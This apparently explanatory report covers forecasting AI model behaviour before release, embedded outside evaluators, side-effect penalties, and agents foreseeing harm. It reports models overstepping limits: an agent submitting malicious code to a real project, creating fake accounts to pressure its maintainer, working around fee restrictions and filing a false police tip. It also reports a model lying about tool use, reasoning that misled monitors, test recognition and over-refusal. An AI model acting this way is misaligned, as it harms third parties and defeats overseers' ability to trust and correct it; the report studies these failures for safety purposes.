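OpenAI also changed its release process, saying it would block a release over deception, unreliability or personality problems even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measured results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates. These changes broadened what OpenAI looks for but did not commit it to predicting how often a fault would occur in use.

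### Extrapolating from a small test to millions of queries

Users noticed the sycophancy within days because it was common. A much rarer failure might never appear in a test of 1,000 queries but happen regularly once people send the model billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests.

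A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refused once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, without waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

They then look only at the most dangerous queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is a reasonable guess at the worst query a developer would meet among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows this rule when n is large:

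−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here c and k are positive constants, which the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. As n grows, the right side shrinks toward zero, so Q(n) rises toward 1.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The chance of a harmful answer is at least 1 in a million for the worst 1 percent of them, and at least 1 in 10,000 for the worst 0.1 percent. In base-10 logarithms, the left side of the formula falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast continues the pattern:

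| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test, but could expect the first million queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts. Small risks can also add up when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

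To measure the forecast error, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method.

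If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. The average error in the probability itself was less than two percentage points, so many of these misses probably involved tiny chances, such as one in a billion instead of one in a trillion. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

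In a smaller, more realistic trial, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers to each query and counted those containing a key piece of dangerous information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

This method concentrates on the most dangerous cases, so it avoids the mistake in the Gulf of Mexico oil reviews, which concentrated on the most likely spill. But its test so far has been fairly easy, because the researchers drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, and the large set was at most about 1,000 times bigger. Real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The results show that the extrapolation often works, but they don't show that it predicts what happens after a release.

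### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model behavior with behavior in real use. In December 2025, its researchers described tests built from past ChatGPT conversations. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

The developers start with recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, another AI model, checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

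The full test was for GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. These are six of the 20 results, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Misbehavior | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
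| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, which correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. A developer who saw that prediction could try to fix the problem before release. The worst prediction, in the last row, was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across this release and two earlier ones, which the researchers analyzed retrospectively.

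Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. This is a small sample, but Buckley found a similar pattern in Australian impact statements, whose predictions were least accurate when the harm was worse than predicted.

The 20 forecasts average 66 percent by the scoring method that Buckley appears to have used, compared with 44 percent in Australia. However, OpenAI had an easier task, because a new model usually behaves much like the one before it. Forecasting no change in any rate would have scored 62 percent.

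Williams and colleagues made the same comparison with a stricter statistical test they had chosen in advance, and found no evidence that their method predicted better overall than assuming no change. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories a developer most needs to predict, but looking only at them favors the method, because assuming no change is always wrong there by at least that factor and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be.

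The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows the later forecasts. Only the first set could have informed the decision to release the model, and it also did no better overall than assuming no change.

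The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as how its tools responded. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a company can fix its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask for.

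Replaying conversations can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The false searches first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that model's release and found that an automated search of the replies would have caught the problem beforehand. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

The method has another advantage over conventional tests, which models can often recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the examples in each group of conventional tests as tests. It labeled only 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests of OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra less useful for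 this reason.

Two limits are harder to remove. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the result, a harm it can't detect will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate. The grader also assesses only replies, so it can count those that encourage emotional dependence but not the users who become dependent.

The other limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If 500 million people each received ten replies a week, that failure would happen about 500 times a week. Developers therefore still need tests designed to provoke rare failures, and perhaps extrapolation of the kind Jones and colleagues tried.

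### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

AI developers write their own system cards, much as American project developers can now write their own environmental impact statements. Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are usually available only to the company. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast but would still need the company's records to check it.

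Until late 2026, outside evaluators often needed the developer's permission to publish. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions.

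Evaluators could still be critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But readers could not know whether a company had blocked other reviews.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and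 not to depend on it financially, a standard that the consultants who forecast water quality for mining companies did not meet.

The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where they have to rely on its judgment.

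METR also used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement is useful, although METR published it almost four months after mid-July.

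OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

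OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

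Working inside a company lets evaluators start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the worst harms could occur while the company is using the model internally, before release. Many environmental impact statements, such as the one for the Paint Creek dam, also came too late.

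None of these arrangements is primarily an audit of whether developers' predictions came true. The closest is Transluce's six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). If Transluce can compare test results with what the models later did in use, it could show whether the tests predicted that behavior, which most system cards leave open.

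### Publishing forecasts beside results

No developer appears to routinely publish its predictions beside the outcomes for each release. OpenAI has come closest with its GPT-5.4 study, and Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards could include both predictions and outcomes. The card for GPT-6 Astra contains part of what this comparison would require. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The next step would be to publish the rates from actual coding work beside those from the simulation.

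OpenAI should have much of the data needed for such comparisons, because it says in the same card that it monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use it with tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the observed rates of misaligned behavior may be less reliable than before.

Feedback could also come much faster than it does for most environmental projects. The period OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 ended 20 days after the company registered its first forecasts, whereas correcting the timing of the Glen Canyon floods took nine years. But a company that publishes precise forecasts makes its errors easier for critics to identify than a competitor with a vague system card does. American agencies have had a similar reason to avoid precise predictions, and developers will probably keep avoiding them unless regulators or customers ask every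 company for the same figures.

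## AI agents that must foresee side effects before acting

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by running programs, editing files or using websites. Developers assess a model before they release it, but they can't predict every action its agents will take, so they also instruct the agents to consider side effects before acting.

### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email. They should also notice which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves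 while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". These aims can conflict, because each detail an agent fills in is an assumption the user hasn't checked.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how much difference Claude's own action makes. On long tasks, Claude should avoid delaying the work with questions, for example by making choices people can easily reverse. But pausing for human approval is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude can't finish a task within the rules, it may report that. It should be especially careful about concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply.

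Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 and asked for comments. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide models from 2027 onward. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

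OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to use good judgment but don't require a written forecast that someone could later compare with the result. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Side-effect penalties, 2016 to 2020

Researchers first tried to build caution into an agent's reward, the score it learns to maximize. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A programmer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need one for everything else in the room. A general penalty for changing the robot's surroundings would make these separate penalties unnecessary.

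Such a penalty needs a baseline, just as an impact statement does. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead compared the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and penalized the agent for making possible states of the world unreachable. But with this baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

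Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalized changes in what the agent could still achieve. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which could be random. For each possible action, the agent estimated how well it could pursue each extra goal afterward, compared with doing nothing for one step:

Adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(nothing)

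Here R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could expect from extra goal i after taking that action. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door. It can push a crate into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it, or take a slower route around the crate. The values below are invented:

| | Do nothing | Push the crate | Walk around |
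|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Extra goal: crate by the window | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Extra goal: crate by the wall | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Extra goal: robot at the charger | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Change divided by 20 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted reward if λ = 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The robot walks around the crate, although its ordinary reward has no term for crates. But if λ is below one-third, the robot pushes the crate, and if λ is above 8, it does nothing.

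The method avoided many side effects in small grid worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also made it work in a larger computer game, using a single randomly generated extra goal (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020).

The method was hard to apply to language models because the agent has to estimate how well it could pursue each extra goal after each possible action. A program can learn this by trial and error in a small grid, but an agent on an office computer can type almost any command. It is also unclear what a useful random goal for a file system would be, and what "doing nothing" means when a server is filling up or a customer is waiting for a reply.

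The penalty also measures only the agent's own options. An agent that emails a patient's records to the wrong address can still do almost everything it could do before, so its penalty would be close to zero.

### Predicting a result before acting

A language model can instead predict an action's effects in words. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues built a web agent that works this way. The agent lists several possible clicks, and a model describes the page each would produce. The model then scores each predicted page for progress on the task. The agent takes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

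This is useful on a live website, where an agent can't try a purchase and then go back. On a benchmark of web tasks, the success rate rose from about 18 to 24 percent. But the agent scored its imagined pages for progress on the task, so it could easily miss a side effect that never appears on the page, such as upsetting the person who receives a message.

The forecasts were often poor. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2025), Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues showed language models two versions of a web page and asked which one would follow from an action. The models were right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *WorldPrediction* (2025), a benchmark by Delong Chen and colleagues, models pick the action that leads from one scene to another. The best models scored 57 percent, while people solved the task perfectly. These models are now out of date, so their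 scores are a poor guide to what agents can foresee in late 2026.

Where possible, testing an action is better than imagining its effects. Many programs can list the files a command would delete without deleting them, and an engineer can try a change on a copy of a database. But customers don't use the copy, so the test can't show how the change would affect them.

Tests from 2026 examined more directly whether models foresee harm to people and whether foreseeing it changes what they do. The most detailed test followed a real incident.

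### An attack on a real software project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

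In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers restarted the run just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary to show that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it about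 the consequences.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The plain prohibition worked much better than 16 pieces of evidence about the consequences, although a 12 percent attack rate is still dangerous.

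Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three Claude models.

The researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

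| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
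| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but its stated reasons suggest that it might attack if attacking were easier. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an agent weighs side effects.

The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models may be safer, or they may be better at recognizing a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. They raised the possibility of such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32 percent rate may not reflect how it would act on the real internet.

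### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also caused side effects in less hostile settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
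- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

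The false tip could have wasted a detective's time, which an agent could easily have foreseen by asking who reads the form. The cases involving fees and tokens did not require a forecast. A website owner who charges for data has already indicated what is allowed, and an agent can respect that without working out who would be harmed.

### Failing to foresee harm and failing to stop

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and found two problems, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The three models failed in different ways:

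| Model | How it interpreted the situation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | It stopped as soon as it recognized the mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognized a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | It attacked, but did so much less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorized the attack |
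| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | It kept attacking in reruns with clearer signs of real harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

Reruns of this kind help separate the two failures. An agent that stops when it gets better information probably lacked foresight, but better forecasts won't be enough for one that can describe the harm and continues anyway. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission. Mythos 5 had a more serious problem, because clearer evidence changed its description of the harm more than its actions. The research model is harder to classify because it stopped in the original incident but continued the attack in most reruns.

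Mythos 5 may have behaved this way because it rarely considered the consequences while it was working. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent that can correctly answer a question about harm may never consider it unless asked.

Another explanation is that the task distorted the model's reading of the evidence. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but if the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite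 conclusion.

Anthropic's experiments on its own incident support this explanation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the earlier steps, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence reasonably well when it had no unfinished task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for completing tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

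The researchers asked their questions separately from the task, so the results don't show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had had to predict the harm just before acting. It might have stopped or written another bad argument.

### Freeing disk space, step by step

A more ordinary task shows how an agent could make a forecast and use it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes (GB) on a laptop that has 10 GB left. The agent finds three candidates and writes down what it expects:

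| Action | Expected gain | Expected side effect | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 30 GB of saved software downloads | 30 GB | Slower installations later | Yes, by downloading them again |
| Compress 25 GB of old activity logs | 20 GB | Slower searches of the logs | Yes |
| Delete a 60 GB project folder that nobody has opened for a year | 60 GB | Possible loss of the only copy | No |

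Moving the folder to the trash would be easy to undo but would free no space, because the trash is on the same disk. The agent would need another disk to free the space and still be able to restore the folder.

The agent leaves the folder alone and predicts that the first two actions will raise free space from 10 to 60 GB, give or take 2 GB, without breaking any installed program. It then tries a small part of the plan by deleting 3 GB of saved downloads. It expects 13 GB of free space but finds only 10.4 GB.

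The agent stops to find out why. Most of the deleted files shared their storage with installed programs, so the data is still on the disk. If the other downloads are similar, deleting all 30 GB will free only about 4 GB. The agent then compresses one log, which shrinks as expected, and compresses the others. Deleting the remaining downloads as well would leave the laptop with about 34 GB free, 16 GB less than the user wanted.

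The agent then asks about the project folder and offers to copy it to an external drive, check the copy and only then delete the original. Without the small trial, it would have finished 26 GB short of its forecast and might have deleted the folder to make up the difference.

The procedure resembles adaptive management at Glen Canyon Dam, except that the agent learns of its error within seconds. But a small trial can easily miss a rare harm, such as the loss of the only copy of a contract, just as a small test of a model before release can. Even if the trial caused that loss, measuring free space would not reveal it, so a backup protects the user better than a forecast does.

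### What the caution costs

Asking for approval takes people's time. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve every action, each request takes two minutes, and one action in 500 would have caused a serious loss. The user spends almost 17 hours answering requests for each loss prevented, and may start approving them without reading. If only one action in ten is hard to undo, and those actions cause nearly all the serious losses, asking only about them would take less than two hours per loss prevented.

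An agent that looks for possible harm can also refuse harmless work, because it can nearly always find a way for an action to go wrong. The robot with a very high λ effectively refuses such work when it stands still. Refusing has side effects too. If the agent won't delete anything, the laptop fills up and the user may lose unsaved work. Askell and colleagues treat excessive caution as a drawback for this reason.

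Agents may also write predictions without using them to decide what to do. If a developer rewards an agent whenever its forecast matches the result, the agent can score well with vague forecasts such as "this may affect some files". It can also choose an action first and then write a forecast to justify it. The invalid arguments in AISI's experiments look much like such justifications.

Such arguments can mislead the systems that monitor the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own exercises. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

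A developer could have a separate copy of the model, without access to the task's history, predict the effects of a proposed action. Anthropic's experiment with fresh copies suggests that this copy's forecasts would be less biased, but with less information about the task, it might block more harmless actions. Another program should measure the action's effects so that the agent can't adjust the record to fit the forecast.

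For irreversible actions, developers also need protections that work when the forecast is wrong or the agent ignores it. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behavior in its four incidents. It also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended.
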